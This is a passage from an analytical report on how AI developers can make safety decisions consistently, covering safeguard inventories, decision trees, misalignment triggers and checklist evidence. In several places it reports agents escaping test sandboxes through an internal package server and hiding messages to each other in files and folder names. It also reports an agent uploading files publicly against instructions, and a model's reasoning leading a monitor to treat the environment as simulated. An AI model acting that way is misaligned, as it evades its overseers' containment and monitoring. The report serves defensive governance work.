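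METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR's November work on automated research is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

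### Does capability testing justify weaker safeguards?

Developers have a good reason to reduce safeguards in capability tests. If a classifier blocks every attempt to write an exploit, the testers learn how good the classifier is, but not whether the model could have written the exploit. The developer might then underestimate the model and release it with too little protection.

But this reason justifies removing only the safeguards that would spoil the measurement. The others can stay on, and the company may need extra ones to make up for those it removed. The table shows how this test applies to Anthropic's evaluations.

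| Measure | Would it spoil a hacking test? | Was it in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks hacking | Yes | No, by design |
| Check that the sandbox is sealed | No | No reliable process |
| Instructions on which systems are in scope | Very little | No |
| Live monitor that stops out-of-scope runs | No, if it ignores permitted attacks | Only on some high-risk tests |
| Automated review of every transcript | No | Generally only a sample |

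Only the first row follows from the need to measure capability. The missing scope instructions are particularly hard to justify because adding them takes almost no effort. The prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic now recommends giving boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because an instruction still applies even if the network is misconfigured.

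Some tests need an internet connection, so they can't run in a sealed sandbox. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Such a test has to rely on the monitor and the written scope instead of isolation. Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

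The capability argument is much weaker for the contractor platforms. Some red-teamers may have needed unfiltered answers, but that doesn't explain why about 50,000 people got them. Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users also depend on staff vetting, which the contractors hadn't had. Vendors vetted them instead, often poorly, and the logging that might have compensated was off.

In the same September assessment, Anthropic (2026) examined whether its production safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three. The classifiers that stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to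 treat the environment as simulated.

Running the evaluations with the public classifiers on would have blocked the exercise along with the attack. The live monitors that Anthropic built afterwards, which look for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access, are a better candidate. Anthropic found that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is encouraging but somewhat overstates how well they work, because the company designed them after it knew what had happened. The failure of the monitors that read reasoning is more useful to other developers. If one model can persuade another not to raise an alarm, a company needs at least one check that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as a record of network connections.

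### Building a surface inventory

A surface inventory lists every route to a company's models and the safeguards on each. No single published standard covers the whole procedure, but the failures above suggest what it needs, and some of Anthropic's new measures provide parts of it.

The first step is to find the surfaces. Asking each team for a list is quick, but teams forget old tools and may not think of a vendor's platform as theirs. An engineer can also start from the servers that run the models. Every request arrives with a credential and settings, so the engineer can take a month of requests, group them by credential and flag, and match each group to a named surface and owner. Any group without a match is a surface that nobody has listed. In Anthropic's case, this would have shown a huge volume of traffic under an internal-use flag, from far more people than the company employs. Partners'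 test environments need a separate search through contracts and access agreements, because their network settings don't appear in the developer's own records.

Each entry should give the model, the users, who vetted them, what the model can reach, which safeguards are on and what the system records. The engineer should also list every flag that weakens a safeguard and everything else that flag changes, because a flag described as "turns off blocking" may also turn off logging.

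The company should then sort the surfaces by capability and exposure. It can take capability from its existing evaluations. Exposure depends on who can reach the model and what the model can reach. If fifty thousand contractors have open-ended conversations with a model, exposure to misuse is high even if the model has no tools. A hacking test run by two trusted employees creates little exposure to misuse, but it endangers outside systems if the network is open. The label "internal" doesn't measure either kind of exposure, so it shouldn't decide a surface's class.

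Each class then gets a minimum set of safeguards. For a highly capable model, the minimums might look like this:

| Class | Safeguards that stay on | What an approver may reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Many outside users, such as a public product or contractor platform | Blocking classifiers, logging, review of flagged conversations | Blocking, for named and vetted users only |
| Staff using agents on company systems | Logging, monitoring, permission checks | Blocking on a stated subject |
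| Hazardous test with no need for the internet | Verified isolation, written scope, live monitor, logging | Classifiers that would spoil the test |
| Hazardous test that needs the internet | Written scope, live monitor proven to stop a run, logging | Isolation, and classifiers that would spoil the test |

Logging appears in every row because it is how a company discovers its other mistakes. Stored conversations can hold private or dangerous material, so access to the logs needs its own limits. A less capable model could have lower minimums.

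Anthropic has adopted an approach close to the one in the third row. It has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices, and it applies the same practices to its own evaluations. By default, these tests run in a sandbox without internet access (block-by-default settings are covered in a later section). Before every evaluation, the tester checks the configuration and confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another way to finish. The tester also runs a monitor that can end the exercise.

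A list of safeguards only shows what people believe is running. In July, Anthropic could have had a complete inventory with an entry that read "no internet access", and that entry would have been wrong. So someone has to test each safeguard on each surface, with an ordinary user's access. For a sandbox, the tester tries to open an outside web page. For a biology classifier, the tester can send a harmless phrase that engineers have programmed the classifier to block, then check that the system refused it, logged it and sent it to a reviewer. If the company had sent such a phrase from a contractor's account every week, it could have found the missing filter within days of May 2025.

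Safeguards that a team deliberately set up can still fail without anyone noticing. In another failure that Anthropic disclosed in August, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had not worked for several generations of models, and nobody had noticed. The causes thezvi quotes from the report include wrong settings and poor communication between teams about what the filters should do. Regularly testing the filters with a planted transcript would probably have exposed the fault, whichever team had caused it.

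Systematic checks can find many faults. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and had their owners test and repair them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems that ranged from wrong settings to tasks a model could cheat on. Training environments are not the same as surfaces, but the figure suggests how many faults can build up when a company adds things faster than it checks them. Few companies will want to stop changes for a month, but they could start by checking the surfaces where both capability and exposure are high.

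The last step is to record the remaining differences and the reasons for them. Suppose a company wants 40 vetted red-teamers to work without its biology filter. The record would include their names, the purpose, the manager who approved it, an end date, and the conditions that logging stays on and staff read every flagged conversation. An engineer would then switch off blocking for those 40 accounts only. If nobody is willing to take responsibility for a difference, the surface should go back to the minimum for its class. Anthropic is building technical controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection than its new standard, which should catch some unintended differences.

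Differences in safeguards are also easier to challenge when they are written down. Anthropic's August report sets out how much of its internal AI use the company monitors. One monitor covers all the traffic it is meant to read from the most common agent tools, but only 5 percent of similar traffic from elsewhere and 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. Anthropic also leaves out steps in which the model uses no tools, because it assumes these can't do harm. thezvi objects that a company should never leave any zone unmonitored, because a model may plan there or try to persuade a user. Anthropic may have a good answer, such as the cost of reading everything. Either way, its security staff can now argue about a specific exclusion, which nobody could do for the contractor platforms while the disabled filters went unnoticed.

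## Written criteria and decision trees

Even after a company sets minimum safeguards for a surface, reviewers have to decide whether a particular request meets them. How often they agree depends a good deal on how the company words its criteria.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "this test may not have internet access", fixes the answer in advance. A standard, such as "this test must have appropriate isolation", sets a goal and leaves the reviewer to work out what it requires. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The speed limit is easy to apply once someone has chosen the number, whereas the ban takes little effort to write but drivers, police and courts have to interpret it every time.

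A rule is therefore worth the effort when the same decision comes up often. A company that handles hundreds of access requests a month can justify spending a week writing a rule for them. Major releases are rare, and each one raises new questions, so a detailed rule written for one release might be out of date by the next one.

The two forms also produce different mistakes. A rule that bans internet access blocks a harmless test that needs one public web page. A standard that requires "appropriate isolation" would allow the test, but one reviewer may accept a firewall while another insists on a separate machine. A company that replaces the standard with the rule removes most of the noise but may add bias.

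Most real policies mix rules and standards. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes new technical controls that keep high-risk or untrusted workloads off the internet. Other research workloads may use a controlled service to fetch web content, but only case by case. The ban is a rule and the case-by-case permission is a standard. Even the ban needs some judgement, because somebody has to decide which workloads are high-risk or untrusted.

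The ban covers indirect connections as well as direct ones. OpenAI's sandboxes used to get software packages from an internal server, Artifactory, so that they wouldn't have to contact the internet themselves. In the incident, agents exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet, which a ban on only direct connections would have permitted.

A common objection to rules is that they encourage people to look for loopholes. Here the agents found one, although no employee was trying to cheat. The agents had been leaving each other messages in files on the server. After OpenAI rebuilt the server and restricted the requests agents could make to it, the agents put the messages in folder names instead. A rule that forbids a result ("no information may pass between runs") is harder to evade than one that forbids particular methods, but it is also harder to check.

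### SSVC, a decision tree for software flaws

A decision tree replaces one broad judgement with a few narrow questions, and each combination of answers leads to a set outcome. A well-known example in security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues introduced it in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019) as an alternative to CVSS. They considered CVSS's numerical scores a poor guide to what an organisation should do about a flaw, so they designed SSVC to produce a decision instead.

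It has separate trees for organisations that write software and organisations that use it. The tree for users has four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No evidence; a public demonstration exists; yes |
| How exposed is the affected system? | Small; controlled; open |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How badly could it affect safety and the organisation's work? | Low; medium; high; very high |

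The 72 possible combinations of answers lead to four outcomes. The organisation can defer the fix, include it in scheduled maintenance, make it ahead of schedule, or drop other work to make it immediately. If a manager disputes the outcome, an analyst can point to the answer that produced it, which is difficult with a CVSS score such as 7.3. An organisation can also change the tree to suit its tolerance for risk, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has done. Two organisations may therefore treat the same flaw differently and each still be consistent.

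SSVC's developers ran a small pilot in which a handful of analysts independently rated nine flaws. The analysts agreed well on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw but poorly on how it could affect people's safety. This is unsurprising, since analysts can check records of exploitation but have to imagine what harm a flaw could cause. After the pilot, the developers rewrote some of the definitions. A decision tree guarantees that two analysts will reach the same decision only if they give the same answers to its questions.

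### Rules that a program applies

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, October 2026), an assessor scores a project's security controls from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong), using written definitions and only files that anyone can inspect. For limits on how many requests a user may send, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit and 3 a limit that adapts to what users do. A program then combines the scores to rate how feasible each of 54 attack techniques would be, also from 0 to 3. The techniques and the defences against each come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

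Some controls are essential to a defence, and others can substitute for one another. The program calculates:

strength of a defence = the lower of (weakest essential control, strongest substitute)

If the essential controls score 3 and 2, and the substitutes score 0 and 1, the defence has a strength of 1. If any core defence against a technique has a strength of 0, the technique gets the worst rating, however good the other defences are.

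The researchers also used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check 302 statements about the rules, including statements that strengthening a control never makes a rating worse. It found none, which shows that the rules are coherent but doesn't show that the ratings predict real attacks.

Since the program always gives the same output for the same scores, any disagreement must come from the people who assign them. To measure it, two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects. They gave the same score on 18 of the 30 items (60 percent) and were within one level of each other on 29. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41, or 0.58 to 0.73 with partial credit for near misses. They disagreed mostly where the evidence was narrative. A project's documents might describe vulnerability scanning, but no file shows that a scan runs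 automatically.

Huang and colleagues argue that such disagreement is unlikely to change the final ratings much, because nearly all the differences were of one level. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other gave a higher score, and a single 0 can be enough to produce the worst rating. The researchers could check how much this matters by running the program on both sets of scores.

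When the evidence stayed ambiguous after discussion, the assessors kept the lower score. This rule settles disputes the same way every time but biases the scores towards strictness. In one version of the rules, no control could substitute for another, and all five projects in the study got the worst rating on all 54 techniques. The ratings stayed the same even after the researchers raised eight of the controls to full strength. They were consistent but could not distinguish a well-protected project from a poorly protected one. Huang and colleagues suggest trying new rules on a few representative projects first. If, for most of those projects, more than, say, 90 percent of the ratings are the worst possible, the rules are too strict.

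OpenAI already uses a program to enforce one of its rules. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026) describes Control Room, which gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces any output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the job. The program can also check that every job with agents has an approved safety case, which no team of reviewers could do. The quality of the safety case still depends on the people who approved it.

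Automatic rules also repeat an error in every case they apply to. Suppose a rule wrongly treats a certain server as safe, and five requests involve that server. A program using the rule would approve all five. If five reviewers instead each considered one request independently, and each had a 30 percent chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one would notice it is 83 percent (1 − 0.7^5).

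A written rule is easier to correct than a habit. Huang and colleagues keep their rules in a signed file with a version number and a log of the reasons for each change, and every assessment names the version it used. A company that did the same could fix a faulty rule once and then reopen every decision made under the old version.

### Fixed formulas and expert judgement

Psychologists have compared fixed formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, usually by giving both the same information about a person and checking which better predicts what happens. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies of human health and behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6 to 16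 percent. The two did about equally well in the rest. The formulas kept their advantage even over more experienced experts.

Later reviews support this. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) found a 13 percent advantage for statistical methods in its most rigorous group of mental health studies. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covered hiring and university admissions. It found that formulas predicted job applicants' performance more than 50 percent better than experts who combined the same information in their heads.

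Part of the reason is that a formula avoids noise by giving the same fact the same weight on Monday and on Friday. The weights don't have to be precise. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas with equal weights often do well too, if someone has chosen relevant factors.

This helps security teams, which seldom have enough past cases to calculate weights. But the evidence applies only partly to security decisions. The studies had grades, diagnoses or job performance to check the predictions against, whereas a company rarely learns whether a refused request would have caused harm. Attackers might also study the formula to defeat it, which patients and job applicants don't usually do.

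Formulas also can't account for facts that nobody thought to include. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people see such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who may override a formula whenever they like generally do worse than the formula alone. A security team therefore needs some way to depart from its rules, but it should limit the grounds for doing so and record each departure.

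### An invented tree for hazardous tests

The following tree is an invented example for deciding whether an evaluation may run with reduced safeguards, for instance without the classifier that blocks hacking. Every evaluation keeps its logging and written scope, whatever the decision.

| Might the model be highly capable at the harm being tested? | Can anything in the sandbox cause traffic to leave it? | Has the live monitor stopped a planted breach in this sandbox this week? | Outcome |
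|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes or no | Run |
| No | Yes | Yes | Run |
| No | Yes | No | Refer |
| Yes | No | Yes | Run |
| Yes | No | No | Do not run |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refer |
| Yes | Yes | No | Do not run |

"Refer" means the head of security decides and writes down the reason. "Do not run" applies until someone fixes the monitor and tests it again.

Suppose two teams want to run the same hacking test on the same unreleased, highly capable model. Each team has a monitor that passed its check on Monday, and each writes "no internet access" on the form. A reviewer asked to judge whether the isolation was appropriate would probably treat the requests alike.

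The first team's sandbox already contains all the software it needs. A tester tries to open an outside web page from inside it and fails. The answers are yes, no, yes, so the test may run. The second team's sandbox downloads software from an internal server. The tester asks that server for an outside page and gets it. The answers are yes, yes, yes, so the team's request to run its test goes to the head of security. She could approve it on condition that the team first copies the software into the sandbox and cuts the connection, which would make its test the same as the first team's.

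The outcome in this case depends on how the network question is worded. If the question had been "Is the sandbox connected to the internet?", both teams could truthfully have answered no, and both tests would have run. The company's decisions would have been consistent, but the second would have been wrong.

The word "might" in the capability question prevents another kind of gaming, in which a team in a hurry answers no because nobody has tested the model yet. It means an untested model counts as highly capable until someone shows that it isn't.

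This tree is also small enough for its owner to check all eight combinations of answers by hand and confirm that a working monitor or a tighter network never leads to a stricter outcome. Huang and colleagues needed a solver to prove the same property for their much larger set of rules.

Now suppose a third team's sandbox has no outside connection but shares a folder with other test runs. The tree has no question about shared folders, so it would let the test run, even though agents at OpenAI used a shared server to pass each other messages. One answer is to let any reviewer refer any request upwards with a written reason, but let nobody move a request down. This brings back some noise, because cautious reviewers will refer more cases than relaxed ones, but the usual result is a delay rather than an unsafe test. If several referrals give the same reason, the owner of the tree should add a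 question about it.

### Scoring each factor before the whole

Decision trees suit choices that recur in much the same form. For rarer ones, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony propose the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Before looking at the case, the decision-makers list a handful of factors that matter. They then have each factor assessed on its own evidence, as independently of the others as possible, and discuss the factors one at a time. They judge the case as a whole only after every factor has a rating, and can then use their intuition.

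The order matters because people's early impressions affect how they judge the remaining evidence. A committee member impressed by a model's refusal tests may then rate its monitoring generously, even though the two are largely unrelated.

The protocol grew out of interviews that Kahneman redesigned in the 1950s for assessing Israeli army recruits. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, mostly by asking about facts. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an intuitive overall score. He recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the new ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the overall score did as well as the six ratings combined.

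This is encouraging, but the improvement may have come from better questions as much as from the order of the scoring. Nobody appears to have tested the protocol on the release of an AI model. Separate ratings would still let a company compare releases that differ in most other ways. The company might rate the model's dangerous capabilities, how well its safeguards withstood attack, how soon staff would notice misuse, and how easily the company could withdraw the model. If a committee approved one release with a safeguard rating of 8 out of 10 and the next with a rating of 5, its members would have to explain what made up for the lower rating.

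### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The frontier safety policies combine rules and standards on a larger scale. A model that reaches a capability threshold must have stronger safeguards, which makes the threshold similar to a rule, but applying the threshold takes judgement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, who set out the evidence in Risk Reports | Staff, who run early-warning tests |
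| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, through the Risk Report | Staff, who draft a response plan |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance council |
| Who else reviews | A committee of the foundation's board | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside reviewers | Not fixed in advance |

The Google DeepMind column follows the February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. That version lists three internal councils that might approve a response plan but does not specify which will. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

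OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, and much of its discretion lies in interpreting that word. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's recommendations range from approving a deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protection.

Requiring safeguards when a model may have crossed a threshold reduces some of this discretion. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work on Astra, then an unreleased model, because it had determined that Astra models "may have" a Critical level of hacking capability. Staff didn't have to prove that the model had reached that level, so nobody could delay the safeguards by leaving the tests inconclusive. OpenAI also applied the safeguards to all its other cyber-related workloads, so a team couldn't avoid them by switching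 models. But a significant number of workloads had to stay paused until engineers had moved them to environments that met the new requirements.

OpenAI and Anthropic also each have more than one set of rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act, overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal duties, including those under California's SB 53. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the thresholds in the voluntary policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and hacking comes under the compliance framework. A reviewer who has read only one of a company's documents could miss a requirement in the other. A single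 page showing which document covers each danger would help prevent this.

Consistency between companies is further off. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies share features such as internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development, but that each takes its own approach to risk. The same model could therefore need different safeguards depending on which company built it.

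Thresholds also cover only dangers that someone foresaw. thezvi quotes OpenAI as writing that it needs a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The rewrite Constantin reported came after Astra neared a critical threshold for hacking.

### Severity triggers for misaligned behaviour

OpenAI's staff had written categories for safety incidents and for security incidents before July 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that the behaviour of agents does not always fit either. In August the company was therefore writing a separate protocol for misalignment, in four parts:

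- Severity triggers will list which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires.
- An escalation procedure will cover reports from both employees and automated monitors.
- A list of teams will settle who has to take part in the response.
- Decision rights will settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

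The report gives three examples of behaviour that may act as a trigger: attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting round another organisation's security controls. For training runs, OpenAI also plans to set thresholds that separate problems needing immediate containment from those that staff can correct during the run or before the next one.

These triggers would probably have changed at least one decision. In late June, on-call staff found that agents in a hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, and advised that the test could continue. Under the new protocol, the message board alone would count as unauthorised coordination. But OpenAI chose its examples after the incident, so they would be expected to fit it.

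The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (2026) describes an earlier case that is a harder test of the trigger. In April, OpenAI asked a group of agents to complete a workbook together, using only local files. When they had trouble sharing files, one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. OpenAI had asked the agents to work together, so their coordination was authorised. The upload broke an instruction, but the article mentions no technical barrier that the agent had to get past. One responder could call the upload an attempt to get round a boundary, while another could say that an instruction alone is not a boundary. If OpenAI wants both to escalate it, the trigger has to state that an instruction counts as a boundary.

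Public disclosure also depends on judgement. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, has researchers report misaligned behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

Clear decision rights are useful even where the triggers are vague. If two teams disagree about how serious an alert is, a named person with the authority to stop the job can stop it first and classify the alert afterwards. The protocol should give someone else the authority to restart the job, because the person who stopped it may be under pressure to show that the interruption was short. The protocol also needs a trigger for behaviour that fits none of the others, so that responders must report new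 behaviour instead of fitting it to the nearest category.

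## Checklists and what they achieve

The answers in a decision tree are reliable only if somebody has done the checks behind them. In the tree for hazardous tests, one question is whether the live monitor has stopped a planted breach that week, and a busy engineer may forget to plant one. People can guard against such omissions by going through a checklist, which is a short list of steps they already know how to do.

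A checklist also makes it easier for junior staff to speak up. A new engineer may hesitate to ask a senior colleague whether he has tested the network. If her job is to read the questions aloud, she can ask without seeming to accuse him.

A checklist can mark a point where work stops until everyone has answered its questions. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a World Health Organization list with three such points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. During the pause before the first cut, team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

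### How pilots use checklists

A flight crew can use a checklist as instructions or as a check on its memory. With a read-and-do list, the crew reads out each step and does it before moving on to the next. With a do-and-confirm list, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, then use the list to check their work. They miss a step only if they forget it and then also fail to catch it when they go through the list. A read-and-do list has no such second check, so a crew that loses its place after an interruption can skip a step without noticing.

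American regulators expect different methods for different situations. According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), most operators complete the steps and then verify them in normal flight, but in an emergency they read out each step before anyone acts. Pilots set the flaps every day, but few have ever dealt with an engine fire. A security team could divide its checklists the same way. Engineers who build sandboxes every week can do the work and then confirm it, while an engineer cancelling a stolen credential on every surface, perhaps once a year, should read each step first.

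Emergency checklists need rehearsal, though. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian found that many of the developers' expectations about how crews would use these checklists did not match what happens in real emergencies.

Crews also misuse normal checklists. Within 25 months in the late 1980s, three American airliners crashed or ran off a runway in accidents that investigators attributed partly to checklist misuse. For *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1993) watched 42 crews at one airline on 72 flights, without telling the crews the subject of the study. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. The study shows how crews misuse checklists, but it was not meant to estimate how often they do.

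Some pilots took out the card at night without turning on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot and recited the items from memory. Some read out several items at once and got several answers back. In some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up to check the controls, and the other pilot often gave the right answer without looking either. Before one of the three accidents, at Dallas-Fort Worth, a crew member called out "flaps" and a colleague answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light" in less than a second. The flaps were not extended, and the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off.

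Several of Degani and Wiener's design rules respond to these habits. The answer to each item should be the value a pilot sees, such as "airspeed, 125", because a pilot can say "checked" without looking. The most critical items should come first, before an interruption becomes likely. Designers should divide long lists, since some aircraft had as many as 76 items to check before starting the engines. The last item should be an announcement that the list is complete.

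A checklist item can also fail because it comes up too early. One crew in Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, put it off and took off without refuelling. The pilot who reported this estimated that on about 75 percent of the company's departures from Denver, the aircraft did not yet have the required fuel when the crew finished that checklist. In an AI company, an item that depends on an outside partner, such as confirmation of the partner's network settings, can fail in the same way if it comes up before the partner has replied.

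### Infections in Michigan and England

The best-known medical programme aimed to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) followed 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The units promoted five measures: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters patients no longer needed.

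The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 by 16 to 18 months after the programme began. The researchers estimated a 66 percent reduction after adjusting for hospital size and type. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower rates lasted for another 18 months.

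The checklist was only part of this programme. Each unit trained a doctor and a nurse to lead it, put the supplies on one cart and received monthly figures on its infections. If a clinician skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives about chlorhexidine. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and 56 had it in stock six weeks after the letter. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from hospitals buying chlorhexidine.

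How much the checklist contributed is unknown, because the researchers didn't test the parts separately or measure how often staff followed the steps. The study also had no control group, and 48 units supplied no figures from before the programme. But infection-control staff who did not run the programme counted the infections, and the fall in infections was even larger in the 53 units with complete records.

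From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat this success in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infection rates in adult units fell by 60 percent, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, although units varied a good deal in how they detected and reported infections. Groups of units joined at different times, so Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) could compare the trend before and after training. They found that the decline did not speed up afterwards. Infections acquired before patients reached intensive care also fell, which is hard to attribute to the programme.

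Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, studied 17 of the participating units and two that had not joined. Wherever they observed the work, staff knew the recommended measures and used them widely, even in the two units outside the programme. The English result therefore suggests that many hospitals had adopted the measures before the programme arrived, leaving few omissions for a checklist to prevent. It doesn't show that the measures fail.

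### Surgery in eight cities and in Ontario

Haynes and colleagues compared surgical outcomes at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals adopted the 19-item surgical checklist. They followed 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

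The study also has direct evidence about consistency. Before the list, staff confirmed aloud who the patient was and where to operate in 0 percent of operations at one hospital and 100 percent at another. Afterwards the lowest figure was 65 percent, and six of the eight hospitals were above 90. Other steps improved less. When surgeons expected heavy blood loss, staff were supposed to have enough intravenous lines in place before the first cut. They did in 58 percent of these cases before the list and 63 percent afterwards, and some hospitals got worse.

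More consistent practice does not fully explain the better outcomes. At one hospital, staff completed all six measured steps for 94 percent of patients both before and after the change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were part of a study (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but every team knew about the new list.

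Ontario offered a larger test under ordinary conditions, because its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 procedures performed before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with 106,370 performed afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

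### Why the results differ

The results of the two surgical studies differ less than they first appear to. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which was not statistically significant either. Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent, since about 61 percent of its operations were day cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for Ontario runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase, which rules out a fall of nearly half, as in the eight-city study, but not a smaller fall that would still be useful. If the observed difference of 0.06 percentage points were real, there would be one fewer death in about 1,700 operations.

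Weak study design probably made the earlier results look better than they were. A before-and-after comparison with no control group can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes. The eight-city study lasted less than a year, so a general trend had little time to affect its results, but extra attention could have. When Urbach and colleagues wrote in 2014, no randomised trial had shown that a surgical checklist works.

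Poor use is a plausible reason for the small effect in Ontario. Hospitals reported using the list in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health was sceptical of these self-reported figures in an editorial that appears in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams fully completed a mandatory list in only 39 percent of operations, and only those patients had a lower risk of death. This doesn't prove that completing the list lowered the risk, because teams may skip it in rushed operations on the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway.

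Improvement already under way explains the English result well, but it can't explain Ontario's, because a general improvement would have made the checklist there look more effective.

On balance, the evidence supports using checklists as part of a wider change in how people work. In Michigan, staff also had the right supplies to hand, permission to stop a colleague and regular figures on infections. The evidence gives little support to Ontario's approach of making teams complete a checklist and report that they did, which an AI company would be repeating if it only counted completed forms.

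### Anthropic's requirements for outside testers

The practices Anthropic now asks of outside cyber evaluators work well as a checklist, because each item is a known step that a tester could forget. The company called them best practices in August, but its later assessment of its evaluation incidents describes them as requirements. The last column of the table below is a suggestion, since Anthropic's August post doesn't specify what records partners should keep.

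| Requirement | Failure it guards against | Evidence that somebody did it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation before every evaluation | The sandbox has a connection that nobody meant to leave open | A log of failed attempts to reach outside addresses from this sandbox, made after the last change to its settings |
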